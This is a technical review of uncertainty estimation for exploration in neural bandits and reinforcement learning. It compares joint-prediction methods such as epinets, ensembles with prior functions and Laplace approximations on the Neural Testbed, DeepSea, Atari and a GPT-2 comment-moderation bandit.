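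The best plan is to try the unknown action first, keep it if its reward is 1 and drop it otherwise, which gives an expected regret of 0.25. Exact Thompson sampling tries the unknown action with probability one half in each round, and its expected regret is 0.5. An agent with only marginal predictions cannot tell the actions apart, so it searches at random. With 1,000 actions, it needs 1,000 rounds on average to reach the unknown one, and its expected regret is about 250, even if it learns that action's reward from a single try. If it treated successive rewards as independent, it would not learn from that try either.

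Joint predictions can matter even without exploration. In another example by Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two types, and wants the viewer to like at least one. One type almost certainly likes film 1 and almost never likes film 2, and the other type has the opposite tastes, so each film has a marginal probability of 0.5. Films 3 and 4 have marginal probabilities of 0.62. If the service chooses by marginals, it recommends films 3 and 4, and the viewer dislikes both 13% of the time. If it recommends films 1 and 2, the viewer almost always likes one of them.

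### What good joint predictions guarantee

Wen and colleagues prove two positive results. The simpler one covers a single decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on τ outcomes. If the joint loss is within ε of the exact posterior's, the chosen action's expected reward is within √(2ε) of the best possible. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore lowers expected reward by at most 0.1.

The other result covers a bandit with K arms that pay 0 or 1, with any correlations between arms under the prior. In each round, the agent imagines τ outcomes for every arm, samples reward probabilities that fit these outcomes, and takes the best arm under the sample. If its joint predictions are always within ε of the exact posterior's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, then

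Regret(T) ≤ √(½KT ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε))T

The first term is a known regret bound for exact Thompson sampling. The other two add regret in each round, one because the agent predicts only τ outcomes and the other because its predictions are imperfect. An agent that accurately predicts enough outcomes jointly across all arms therefore explores nearly as well as one with the exact posterior.

The bound is too loose to explain results in practice. With 1,000 arms and τ = 10, the term K/√(2τ) is 224 per round, although no agent can lose more than 1 per round. Reducing it to 0.01 would require five billion imagined outcomes per arm. The theorem also shows only that good joint predictions are sufficient for choosing well. An agent with poor joint predictions can still choose well, for example when a greedy policy suits the problem, as it did on several of the real datasets.

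### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark that compares methods on both losses. Each problem starts with a random network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and two output classes. The network labels between 1 and 1,000 random training points, with one of three levels of label noise. A method trains on these points and then predicts new labels, one at a time and in batches of ten. Its score is its loss minus the loss that the true probabilities would incur, so a score of 0 means perfect knowledge of the random network.

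| Method | Accuracy | Marginal loss | Joint loss over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble without prior functions | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

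The hypermodel is a linear function that turns a random index into a full set of network weights, with a prior function added. After tuning, only Langevin sampling stands out even slightly on the marginal loss, and no method is significantly better than the single network. On the joint loss, dropout, the plain ensemble and Bayes by Backprop do no better than the single network. The hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions reduce the joint loss by 19% and 26%, respectively.

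Langevin sampling had the best joint loss but trained for 500,000 mini-batches on each small problem. It took orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods, so the team left it out of the bandit tests. Adding more than about ten members to the plain ensemble made no measurable difference, probably because the members' predictions were too similar.

All of these methods minimise ordinary losses on single outcomes rather than the joint loss, and the successful ones get their joint structure from noise or prior functions. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), which proposes a different way to measure epistemic uncertainty, points out that this works only under assumptions about how the data were generated.

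#### Inputs with many dimensions

The joint loss over ten random points stops being useful when inputs have many dimensions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, explain this with a bag of coins that each have their own unknown bias. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and the test draws ten at random, there is a 96% chance that all ten are different. The flips are then independent, and a model that multiplies marginals gets a nearly perfect score. Random points in 100 dimensions are similarly unrelated. In a logistic regression with five or more dimensions, even batches of 10,000 points gave less than a twofold difference between optimal predictions and always predicting 50%.

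Their remedy, dyadic sampling, draws two random inputs and fills the batch of ten with repeats of those two. The repeats test whether a model predicts matching outcomes at the same input. One repeated input would not be enough, because a model that ignored its inputs and treated every outcome as a flip of the same coin would score perfectly. With two inputs, the ensemble with prior functions again clearly beat the plain one at 100 dimensions. The team concedes that someone could design a method that scores well on this test but badly on larger batches.

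Dyadic sampling also helps settle an earlier disagreement. Wen and colleagues quote Chaoqi Wang and others, who found in 2021 that joint log-likelihoods "provide little new information beyond marginal likelihoods". This is as we would expect from the coin example when inputs are scattered in many dimensions, but the finding need not hold for a bandit agent, which pulls the same good arms repeatedly.

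The 2022 paper repeated the comparison on ten real datasets, including the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, with training sets from ten examples up to the full data. All methods again tied on marginal loss. Their joint losses differed, and correlated at 0.94 with their joint losses on the Testbed (interval 0.86 to 0.99). This is evidence that the Testbed's ranking holds for real prediction problems, but because the datasets were fixed, it is not evidence that the ranking holds for real decisions.

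### The neural bandit

The neural bandit turns the Testbed into a decision problem. Each of 1,000 actions is a fixed list of random numbers, and a random network converts it into the action's probability of giving a reward of 1 instead of 0. There is no changing context, but similar actions tend to have similar rewards, so an agent's network can generalise from the actions it has tried. An agent could try each action 50 times in the 50,000 steps, but that would waste most of the run.

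Osband and colleagues first ran this bandit in *The Neural Testbed*, with 50 numbers per action and 20 random seeds. They also ran smaller versions with 2 and 10 numbers per action, and with 40 and 200 actions. In all three, regret correlated with joint loss on the Testbed but not with marginal loss. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* used 100 numbers per action and 30 seeds, and added the epinet. Every agent used Thompson sampling.

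Regret had a correlation of −0.01 with marginal quality (interval −0.23 to 0.21) and 0.73 with joint quality (interval 0.65 to 0.81). Joint quality therefore accounts for about half of the variation in regret.

The epinet had the lowest regret throughout the run. The regret of the other methods tended to follow their joint losses, which were lower for the ensemble with prior functions and the hypermodel than for dropout and the plain ensemble. The table compares the computation each method needs. Its weight counts assume a base network with two hidden layers of 50 units, and the epinet's layer sizes are those in *Epistemic Neural Networks*.

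| Method | Joint predictions on the Testbed | Trained weights in the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | About the same as a single network | 7,702 |
| Ensemble without prior functions | About the same as a single network | 7,702 per member |
| Hypermodel | Better | Up to 61,616 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Better than the hypermodel | 7,702 per member |
| Epinet | Match a large ensemble with prior functions | 10,583 |

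A 100-member ensemble has 770,200 trained weights, and its prior functions add the same number of fixed weights. The epinet also has about 4,400 fixed weights, but even with these it has fewer weights in total than two ordinary networks. Of the methods that gave good joint predictions, it used by far the fewest weights.

### Does the correlation prove the point?

The marginal correlation is weak evidence that marginal accuracy does not matter, because tuning had already made the methods nearly equal on marginal loss. Apart from Langevin sampling, which was not run in the bandit, their losses ranged from 0.128 to 0.130 on the Testbed, and differences that small could hardly predict regret. Where models differ more in accuracy, the effect on regret can be large, as it was for the linear agents on Covertype.

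The correlation between joint loss and regret is calculated from six methods, each with one point per random seed. Its interval reflects the variation between seeds, not the choice of methods. Three of the six methods have prior functions, and a random ordering would give all three lower regret than the other three one time in 20. Other features that the methods with prior functions share, such as the extra variety that prior functions add before there is any data, could explain both their joint losses and their regret.

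The prior functions also had an unusual advantage. The ensemble's came directly from the process that generated the data and were scaled using the true noise level, and the epinet's fixed networks came from the same family. In a real problem, a designer would not know the right family or scale, and dropout and the plain ensemble have no prior function that could use such knowledge. The comparison is therefore partly between methods with the correct prior and methods without one, much as the Dirichlet-process network had a well-chosen prior on the wheel.

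To check whether the results depended on the exact generating network, the team tried seven activation functions and hidden layers of 5 to 100 units, without retuning. Across these versions, the methods' joint losses stayed highly correlated with their bandit regret, whereas their marginal losses could become negatively correlated with it. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one architecture, but every version was still a random two-layer network with random Gaussian inputs.

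Tuning is another reason for some doubt about the results. The researchers chose each method's settings to minimise the marginal loss plus a tenth of the joint loss. In the 2021 bandit they kept those settings and changed only how the regularisation weakened as data arrived. In the 2023 bandit they tuned every method's weight penalty on the bandit itself, so the regret figures there are somewhat optimistic for all methods.

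The same team also wrote the theorems, built the Testbed and designed the epinet, so independent tests matter more. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) ran Laplace approximations on seven of the Testbed's two-dimensional problems. They scaled the loss so that always predicting 50% scored 1.

| Method | Loss | Accuracy |
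|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 0.381 | 91.6% |
| Single network | 0.391 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, prior tuned during training | 0.567 | 91.6% |
| Laplace, added after training | 0.643 | 91.5% |

Kristiadi and colleagues describe this result as preliminary and did not expect it, since a Laplace approximation should do at least as well as the network it starts from. One possible cause is the formula they used to convert Gaussian uncertainty into class probabilities, which works on one input at a time and so can lose the joint structure. However, they report that other formulas gave comparable results. The same paper highlights the benefits of Laplace approximations for choosing experiments, which is also a sequential decision problem. If both findings hold, a poor score on the Testbed does not rule out good decisions elsewhere.

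Based on their first experiments, with MC dropout on MNIST, Kirsch and colleagues instead questioned whether current approximations can give useful joint predictions for networks with many weights.

### Later work

Researchers have begun using the joint loss to score methods. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), for instance, reports marginal and joint losses, with dyadic sampling over batches of ten. *Experts Don't Cheat* objects that the joint loss assumes a model with a joint distribution, which many networks lack. Its method trains a network to predict pairs of outcomes for the same input, so the network's estimate of its uncertainty at each input can be checked directly, without any assumption about how different inputs relate.

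Evidence about the epinet is mixed. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes a first trial in a live recommendation system, where the researchers judged it effective. In *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that Ensemble++ achieved a better trade-off between regret and computation than either the epinet or an ensemble with prior functions, in a bandit whose reward is a quadratic function of the action.

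Ensemble++ resembles an epinet that is linear in its random index. For an action with learned features h(x), it predicts

h(x)ᵀ(b + Aζ)

where b holds the average output weights, ζ is a random vector that the agent draws in each step, and A is a matrix with one column per direction of uncertainty. The columns play the role of ensemble members, but the agent mixes all of them at random instead of picking one. Even a few columns therefore give a continuous range of predictions.

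Unlike the 2023 epinet, which adds no noise to the rewards, Ensemble++ trains each column to fit random noise attached to the observations, starting from a fixed random prior. This gives its spread the right size in the linear case. Li and colleagues prove that with d features, on the order of d log T columns are enough to keep the covariance AAᵀ between 0.5 and 1.5 times the exact posterior covariance throughout a run of T rounds, with high probability. The regret then grows like d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for linear Thompson sampling.

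These results weaken the case that the epinet is the best design, but they agree with the team's broader claim that small additions to one network can replace large ensembles. Li and colleagues rank methods by regret and computation, so their comparison does not test whether the joint loss would have predicted the same ranking.

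## Reinforcement learning on DeepSea and Atari

A bandit agent sees the reward for each choice immediately. In reinforcement learning, an action also affects what the agent faces next, and the reward it leads to may arrive many steps later. An agent may have to take a long series of unrewarded or even penalized actions to find out whether a reward exists. Researchers call this deep exploration. DeepSea, an artificial puzzle, tests deep exploration almost exclusively, while Atari video games also test the other skills an agent has to learn.

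### States, episodes and deep Q-learning

The agent acts in episodes, such as single plays of a game. At each step it observes a state s, such as the current screen, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r and the next state s′. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 20 steps counts as 0.82.

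The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

and Q-learning uses its right-hand side as a training target. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the state as input and outputs a value for every action. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). To keep this stable, the agent trains on random batches from a replay buffer of past steps and computes the targets with an older copy of the network. Double DQN, a common refinement, picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy.

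Most of these agents explore with epsilon-greedy.

### What delayed rewards demand

Uncertainty about a late reward has to reach the early states that lead to it. The earlier example with situations A and B showed that this happens in an ensemble, where each member trains on its own targets, but not with dropout or noisy networks.

The agent also has to follow one sample for a whole episode. Suppose a corridor of 20 steps leads to a place the agent has never seen, and the place is worth visiting according to half of its posterior samples. If the agent draws one sample per episode, it gets there in half of its episodes. If it draws a new sample at every step, it needs 20 favourable samples in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes.

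*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* tested exploration on a chain of N states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. Three agents used the same ensemble network. Bootstrapped DQN followed one random member for a whole episode, the second agent drew a new member at every step, and the third followed the members' majority vote. Only Bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains. Exploration without a consistent plan needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which exceeds the experiment's 2,000-episode limit from N = 22 onwards.

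In a noisier chain, where moves right succeeded only half the time, the same paper compared Bootstrapped DQN with posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). PSRL draws a complete model of the environment from an exact posterior, computes the best policy for that model and follows it for one episode. Over 2,000 episodes and ten seeds, Bootstrapped DQN had about the same regret as PSRL, although only PSRL started with the list of states.

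### DeepSea

In DeepSea, the agent starts in the top-left cell of an N × N grid and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move left gives 0. The only positive reward is a 1 in the bottom-right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right at every step. The best policy therefore earns 0.99 per episode, and every other policy earns zero or less. The agent has two actions, and the one that moves it right varies at random from cell to cell, so repeating the same action does not work.

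A random agent reaches the corner with probability 2^(−N) per episode. At N = 20 that takes about a million episodes on average, and at N = 50 about 10¹⁵. An agent that learns from its early experience can do even worse than chance, because it learns only that moving right gives a small penalty.

An ensemble can solve DeepSea even if no member initially favors the whole route. If the agent has learned the first ten moves to the right but never tried the eleventh, it needs only one member that values the untried move at more than its small penalty. Training on that member's own targets carries the optimism back to the start, so the next time the agent follows this member, it makes the ten known moves and then the eleventh. If one of 20 members is optimistic at each stage, the agent picks it once every 20 episodes on average and would cover 20 rows in about 400 episodes. Real agents take longer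 because the optimism needs many training steps to reach the start.

#### Ensembles with and without prior functions

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested ensembles of 20 small networks on grids from N = 5 to N = 60, with five seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. All the ensembles beat epsilon-greedy by a wide margin, but only the one with prior functions scaled to large grids, with learning time growing roughly as N³.

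Noisy networks and dropout did poorly. Agents that added a bonus for uncertain actions scaled much worse than the ensemble with prior functions, even with exact counts of how often they had visited each state.

#### The 2023 comparison

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* put the six methods from its neural bandit into a DQN agent that kept one random index throughout each episode. The agents ran on bsuite, the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning, a collection of small tasks that each test an ability such as exploration, memory or assigning credit for a late reward. Each method used the same settings on every task.

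The methods differed most on DeepSea, where only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large grids. The hypermodel beat ordinary DQN on exploration tasks but failed on the hardest ones. Dropout and the ensemble without prior functions behaved much like ordinary DQN. The three methods that improved on ordinary DQN all had prior functions, but the hypermodel's failure suggests that prior functions alone are not enough to solve the hardest tasks.

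Across all of bsuite, methods with better joint predictions on the Neural Testbed again performed better, while the quality of marginal predictions had no strong relation to performance. The epinet matched large ensembles with far less computation, but it was more sensitive to the size of the rewards. All the agents with prior functions needed an adjustment for reward size, so they first acted at random for 100 steps and used the results to rescale their prior functions to mean 0 and variance 1.

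#### One network against twenty

Vashishtha compared his Dirichlet-process network with three other agents on a grid of size 20, with ten seeds and 10,000 episodes. One was BDQN, a double DQN whose last layer is a Bayesian linear regression, introduced in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2018). BDQN is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of neural-linear, with value targets in place of observed rewards. Each agent's networks had a single hidden layer of 20 units. A run counted as solved once the average return over 20 episodes exceeded 0.9.

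| Agent | Episodes to solve | Time per step | Total time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Never, in 10 runs | 0.38 ms | – |
| BDQN | Never, in 10 runs | 0.65 ms | – |
| 20 networks with prior functions | 5,210 | 1.05 ms | 103 s |
| Dirichlet-process network | 602 | 0.43 ms | 5.2 s |

The Dirichlet-process agent needed about a ninth of the ensemble's episodes and less than half its time per step, which together made it 20 times faster on one processor core. With two hidden layers of 64 units, it solved a grid of size 50 in 1,925 episodes on average.

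Much of this advantage comes from an optimistic prior. The synthetic transitions had rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, while a move to the right on this grid carries a penalty of 0.0005. When Vashishtha drew the synthetic rewards from a normal distribution with mean 0, the agent never solved the puzzle. When he used the largest of ten such draws, which averages about 1.5, the agent solved it in every run, taking about 610 episodes. Without any synthetic data, it failed in all ten runs. The ensemble's random prior networks are not shifted upward in this way, so the comparison is partly between an optimistic prior and a neutral one.

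The agent also departs from the exact Dirichlet-process posterior. After 1,000 unrewarded episodes the replay buffer holds 20,000 steps, and under the exact posterior the synthetic data would carry about 0.02% of the total weight, so the agent would stop exploring. Vashishtha therefore counts a step as new evidence only to the extent that the network fails to predict its reward and next state, so thousands of predictable failures barely reduce the weight of the prior. Once the agent finds the goal, the prediction error is large and the prior fades quickly. This is a sensible repair, but the agent's success is little evidence of how well the exact posterior would work.

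Three smaller tests gave mixed results:

- **RiverSwim.** The agent can collect 0.05 downstream or swim against a current towards a reward of 1. The Dirichlet-process agent took 27 episodes with a zero-mean prior, compared with 44 for DQN and 7 for PSRL with its exact posterior. A pessimistic prior trapped 80% of the runs downstream.
- **MountainCar.** The car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The Dirichlet-process agent took 17 episodes and an ensemble took 15, but the single network trained 3.8 times faster.
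- **N-Chain.** This is a corridor with a small lure at the start. The Dirichlet-process agent had less than a quarter of the ensemble's regret, but its prior assigned a reward of about 1 to the correct action and about 0 to the wrong one, so it began with the answer.

### Why a last-layer posterior fails on DeepSea

BDQN's failure is unexpected, since neural-linear explored well on the 2018 wheel bandit. In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) attribute the failure to the correlations between states rather than the size of the uncertainty at any one state.

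In a simple example, a route of L steps ends in an unknown reward r with posterior N(0, 1), and leaving the route at any point gives a reward of exactly 0. If the sampled r is above 0, going forward is the best action at every step, so Thompson sampling with the exact posterior completes the route with probability 1/2, whatever its length. An agent that keeps the same distribution for the value of going forward at each state, but samples those values independently, goes forward with probability 1/2 at each step. It therefore completes the route with probability 2^(−L), the same as a random agent.

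The paper proves this limit for any posterior that treats the values of different states and actions as independent, and as symmetric around the same value within each state. This holds whatever the variances are, so an agent can pass the right amount of uncertainty back through the Bellman equation and still explore no better than chance. The paper also proves that a posterior can lead to the same choices as exact sampling without passing the variances back correctly.

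BDQN's values are not strictly independent, because all states share the regression weights of an action, but its features don't tie a state's value to the values of the states that follow it. The uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) agent passes variances back from later states to earlier ones but draws values independently. In a test on a binary tree, where only an unbroken sequence of L "up" moves earns a reward, both agents did no better than uniform random exploration, while Bootstrapped DQN solved large trees.

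Earlier studies had found that BDQN solved similar puzzles easily. Janz and colleagues trace this to tied actions, where the same button always meant "up". BDQN prefers "up" when φ(s)ᵀ(w_up − w_down) is positive, where φ(s) are the features of the state and the w are the weights of the two actions. With one positive feature, the sign is the same in every state, so half of all random draws of the weights take the agent up all the way, and it solves a tree of any size in a median of one episode. DeepSea prevents this by randomly varying which button means which action.

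Vashishtha instead blames the features, as he did for neural-linear on the wheel. They may be close to zero in unfamiliar states, and the regression may include outdated ones. Both problems may contribute, but the independence argument accounts for more of the evidence because it predicts failure even with perfect features and explains why BDQN succeeds when the actions are tied.

BDQN is also at a disadvantage because it redraws its weights after a fixed number of steps instead of once per episode. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar prove a regret bound for a different agent, which has d known features, keeps separate weights for each step of the episode, and draws all of them at the start. Its regret over T episodes grows no faster than d√T, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the episode length.

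#### Successor Uncertainties

Janz and colleagues restore the missing correlations with one network. They write the expected reward of a step as φ(s, a)ᵀw. The value of an action is then ψ(s, a)ᵀw, where ψ, the successor features, is the expected discounted sum of the features φ from that step on. A Bayesian linear regression on the immediate rewards gives a Gaussian posterior for w, and the agent draws one w to compute all its values. If the sampled w gives a distant step a high reward, every state on the way there gets a higher value too.

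On the binary tree, the method did about as well as Bootstrapped DQN with about 1/25 of the computation. On DeepSea, its fitted learning curve gives about 200 episodes at size 20 and 1,980 at size 50. The figures for the Dirichlet-process agent, a 2018 method that builds the right correlations into the last layer, were already similar, at 602 and 1,925. The two studies used different networks, so the gap at size 20 is only a rough guide. The method also treats the learned transitions between states as certain, which can make its uncertainty too small.

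### Atari

The Arcade Learning Environment lets an agent play Atari 2600 games from the screen image. Most studies train for 200 million frames per game, which is 50 million decisions because the agent repeats each action for four frames. To compare games, researchers rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1.

#### Bootstrapped DQN

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* tested its agent on 49 Atari games. The agent's ten output heads shared the network's image-processing layers, which kept the running time within 20% of DQN's. It reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average and collected far more reward during training, but its peak scores were similar to DQN's.

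On Atari, the agent trained every head on every step instead of bootstrapping, because resampling would have required more training and made no difference to the results. The heads still learned distinct policies, probably because each had its own starting weights and targets.

#### BDQN

Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar compared BDQN with their own double DQN on 15 games, in runs of 5 to 100 million steps. BDQN scored higher on all 15, by a median of 300%, and needed little extra computation beyond occasionally inverting a matrix with 512 rows.

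The baseline makes these gains hard to interpret. The researchers scored double DQN while it was still taking random actions. It scored 18.8 on Pong this way, and the same agent reached the maximum of 21 once they reduced the randomness. Scores also vary widely between implementations. On Demon Attack, double DQN scored 3,800 in this study, 9,700 in the paper that introduced it and 98,450 in the Bootstrapped DQN study. Compared with the double DQN scores from the Bootstrapped DQN study, BDQN wins on eight of the 15 games, loses on six and ties on Pong, although the runs differed in length.

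The same authors tried a Thompson-sampling agent with dropout, which did no better than random play. Their version of Bootstrapped DQN did no better, so the implementation may have been part of the problem. They also list published scores for a DQN with noisy layers, which are higher than the original double DQN scores on seven of the 15 games and lower on six. They warn that the table is not meant for comparing methods.

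#### Successor Uncertainties

Janz and colleagues trained on the same 49 games for 200 million frames, with three seeds, and took the other agents' scores from earlier work.

| Agent | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 1.06 | 2.09 | 5.95 | 38 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.76 | 1.60 | 5.16 | 33 |
| UBE | 0.38 | 1.07 | 4.14 | 25 |
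| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 24 |

The agent beat Bootstrapped DQN on 36 games and DQN on 42. The order of the top two agents matches the theory, but the size of the gaps depends on which baseline is used.

### Better exploration or better learning

Bootstrapped DQN uses the double DQN update, so double DQN is its natural baseline, and the 2016 study trained both on the same games. In its tables, each method has the higher best score on 24 games, and they tie on Pong. The median human-normalised score, calculated from those tables, is 1.54 for Bootstrapped DQN and 1.64 for double DQN. Bootstrapped DQN's lead of 0.60 over plain DQN in the table above therefore seems to come more from the improved update and other training details than from exploration.

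Bootstrapped DQN learned faster early on, but a training detail explains much of that too. Gradients from ten heads act like a higher learning rate in the shared layers, so the researchers normally divided them by ten. On 14 games, the average score over the first 20 million frames (higher is better) was 0.35 for double DQN, 0.41 for Bootstrapped DQN with the division and 0.62 for Bootstrapped DQN without it. Both versions of Bootstrapped DQN chose actions the same way, yet dropping the division added more than three times as much to the score as the ensemble had. A double DQN with a higher learning rate would have been a useful control. The undivided version also tended to converge early to worse policies, so its advantage was mostly in speed.

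Voting also contributes to the best scores. During evaluation, Bootstrapped DQN's ten heads voted on each action, and the vote often beat every individual head. Averaging several predictions usually helps even without exploration.

Sharing data among diverse heads can also make learning harder. With ten heads, each controls a tenth of the episodes, so about 90% of its training data come from actions chosen by other heads. A head that overestimates an action's value corrects the error most directly by trying that action, which it can seldom do. The ensemble may therefore gain from diversity and voting while each head learns less well than a single agent would from its own experience. Bootstrapped DQN's near tie with double DQN is consistent with these effects offsetting each other, but doesn't prove that they do.

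BDQN gives the clearest reason to separate the two effects. It explored no better than chance on the binary tree and never solved DeepSea, yet it improved on its baseline in all 15 Atari games. Deep exploration is very unlikely to explain those gains. A more likely explanation is that solving the last layer by regression uses the replay buffer better than gradient steps do. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar disagree because BDQN beat an earlier agent that combined a similar regression with epsilon-greedy, but they could compare the two on only one game.

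The games on which Successor Uncertainties gained most also suggest that its advantage comes from better learning rather than better exploration. It scored 13,754 on Space Invaders and 68,740 on Seaquest, compared with 2,893 and 9,083 for Bootstrapped DQN. Space Invaders gives points for every hit, so an agent can find rewards without a long plan. The method also trains its network to predict immediate rewards and future features as well as values, which may improve what the network learns. Comparing it with an agent trained the same way that always takes the action with the highest mean value would show how much the sampling adds.

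Simple exploration generally works well on Atari games. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* notes that in many of them small rewards lead toward larger ones, so random actions are enough to get started. Random actions would fail in a game that gave a small reward for dying.

Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known exception, with hundreds of steps between rewards. DQN received no reward in 200 million frames. Bootstrapped DQN found the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn to return to it, and its best score was 100. Successor Uncertainties scored 0. UBE had the highest score of the four, 499, although by the independence argument it should explore no better than chance. The theory therefore doesn't predict the ranking on a single game very well.

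An ensemble with prior functions did better. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* added them to a stronger baseline, with double Q-learning and a replay buffer that favours surprising steps, and averaged three seeds at each of several prior scales. The prior functions qualitatively changed the agent's behaviour and were critical to exploring the game. This agrees with the DeepSea result, but it comes from one game. Vashishtha's tests include no Atari games, and his method would face an additional difficulty there. On DeepSea, the synthetic data are drawn uniformly from all the cells of the grid, but on Atari the designer would need a way to generate plausible screens that the agent has never seen.

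## Large pretrained networks in text moderation and recommendation

Most agents in the earlier tests used networks small enough to train from scratch, sometimes ten or twenty at a time. Text moderation and recommendation systems usually start from a large network pretrained on other data. Even the base version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is small by current standards, has 124 million weights, and a full covariance matrix over them would take up about 60 petabytes. The table shows how much each method must store besides the network in a two-action bandit.

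| Method | Extra numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Full Laplace | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 1.1 billion |
| Diagonal Laplace | 124 million |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.2 million |
| Epinet with one hidden layer of 256 units | 220,000, plus a fixed prior network |
| MC dropout | None |

### Comment moderation as a bandit

Felicioni and colleagues compared the four of these methods that need the least computation with a greedy agent on comment moderation. They replaced GPT-2's output layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that predicts the rewards for publishing a comment and for holding it back. At each step the agent gets 32 comments and chooses an action for each. Holding a comment back always earns 0.5. Publishing earns 1 if the comment is harmless and −0.5 if it is toxic, so publishing has the higher expected reward when the chance of toxicity is below one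 third. A run lasts 100 steps, or 3,200 comments.

The text comes from four labelled datasets. For comparison, the table gives the regret per comment of two agents that do not learn, calculated from these rewards.

| Task | Share of toxic text | Never publish | Always publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 36% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Film reviews, with negative ones counted as toxic | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
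| Offensive tweets | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hateful tweets | 42% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

An agent learns nothing from a comment it withholds, so a few toxic comments early on can make a greedy agent stop publishing permanently, just as it can stop eating mushrooms in the mushroom bandit task.

### A prior centred on the pretrained weights

The zero-centred prior behind ordinary weight decay makes little sense for a pretrained network, because it pulls the learned weights back towards zero. Felicioni and colleagues instead centre the prior on the pretrained weights. Only the new output layer, which has no pretrained values, keeps a prior mean of zero.

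Their greedy agent trains after each step on the newest 32 comments alone, minimising

Σ(r − f(x, a))² + λ|θ − θ_old|²

where θ_old holds the weights from the previous step, and λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The dropout, epinet and last-layer Laplace agents use the same loss. It saves the agent from going back over old comments, but it can also make the agent forget them. Suppose the model has a single weight, the feature is always 1 and λ is 1. The minimum is then at

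θ = (32·r̄ + θ_old)/33

where r̄ is the average reward in the new batch. The old estimate keeps only 3% of the weight, however many comments went into it. Exact regression would give the tenth batch about a tenth of the weight.

Diagonal Laplace avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the curvature accumulated from earlier batches. In the one-weight example, it matches exact regression. Last-layer Laplace also accumulates curvature, but uses it only to set the spread of its samples. After 100 batches, the standard deviation of its samples would be right for 3,200 observations, while their mean would depend on roughly the last 32, so the spread would be about ten times too small.

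Real forgetting is milder for two reasons. First, a batch of 32 comments gives no information about most directions in a space of 124 million weights, and the penalty keeps the weights in place along those directions. Second, training stops early. With 50 epochs per batch and a learning rate of 0.00003, the optimiser moves each weight by at most about 0.0015 per batch if each epoch is one gradient step. Even so, a greedy agent retrained on all past comments would have been a useful baseline, and it would have been practical with only 3,200 comments.

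### Which approximation worked best

Felicioni and colleagues repeated each run 20 times. They plot the regret curves but don't list the final values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the margins between them. The table compares each method's final regret with the greedy agent's.

| Method | Online comments | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Lowest of all | Lowest of all | Lowest of all | Lowest of all |
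| Epinet | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Diagonal Laplace | Lower | About equal | Lower | Lower |
| MC dropout | Lower | About equal | About equal | Lower |

The greedy agent's regret varied widely between runs. In some runs it settled on one action early and kept to it, so its average regret mixes these runs with good ones.

The researchers repeated the hateful-tweet task with a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Last-layer Laplace again had the lowest regret, and the Thompson-sampling agents generally beat the greedy one.

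#### Diagonal against last-layer Laplace

Last-layer Laplace treats the features as certain and stores a hundredth as many numbers as the diagonal version, yet it did better on every task. Felicioni and colleagues suggest that the diagonal version did worse on film reviews because they had tuned every method on online comments. Another possible cause is that the diagonal version adds noise to all 124 million weights, and the effects of that noise on the prediction add up. The tuning results point to this, since the search chose a prior variance of 0.0001 for the diagonal version, the smallest value available, and 0.01 for last-layer Laplace, the largest.

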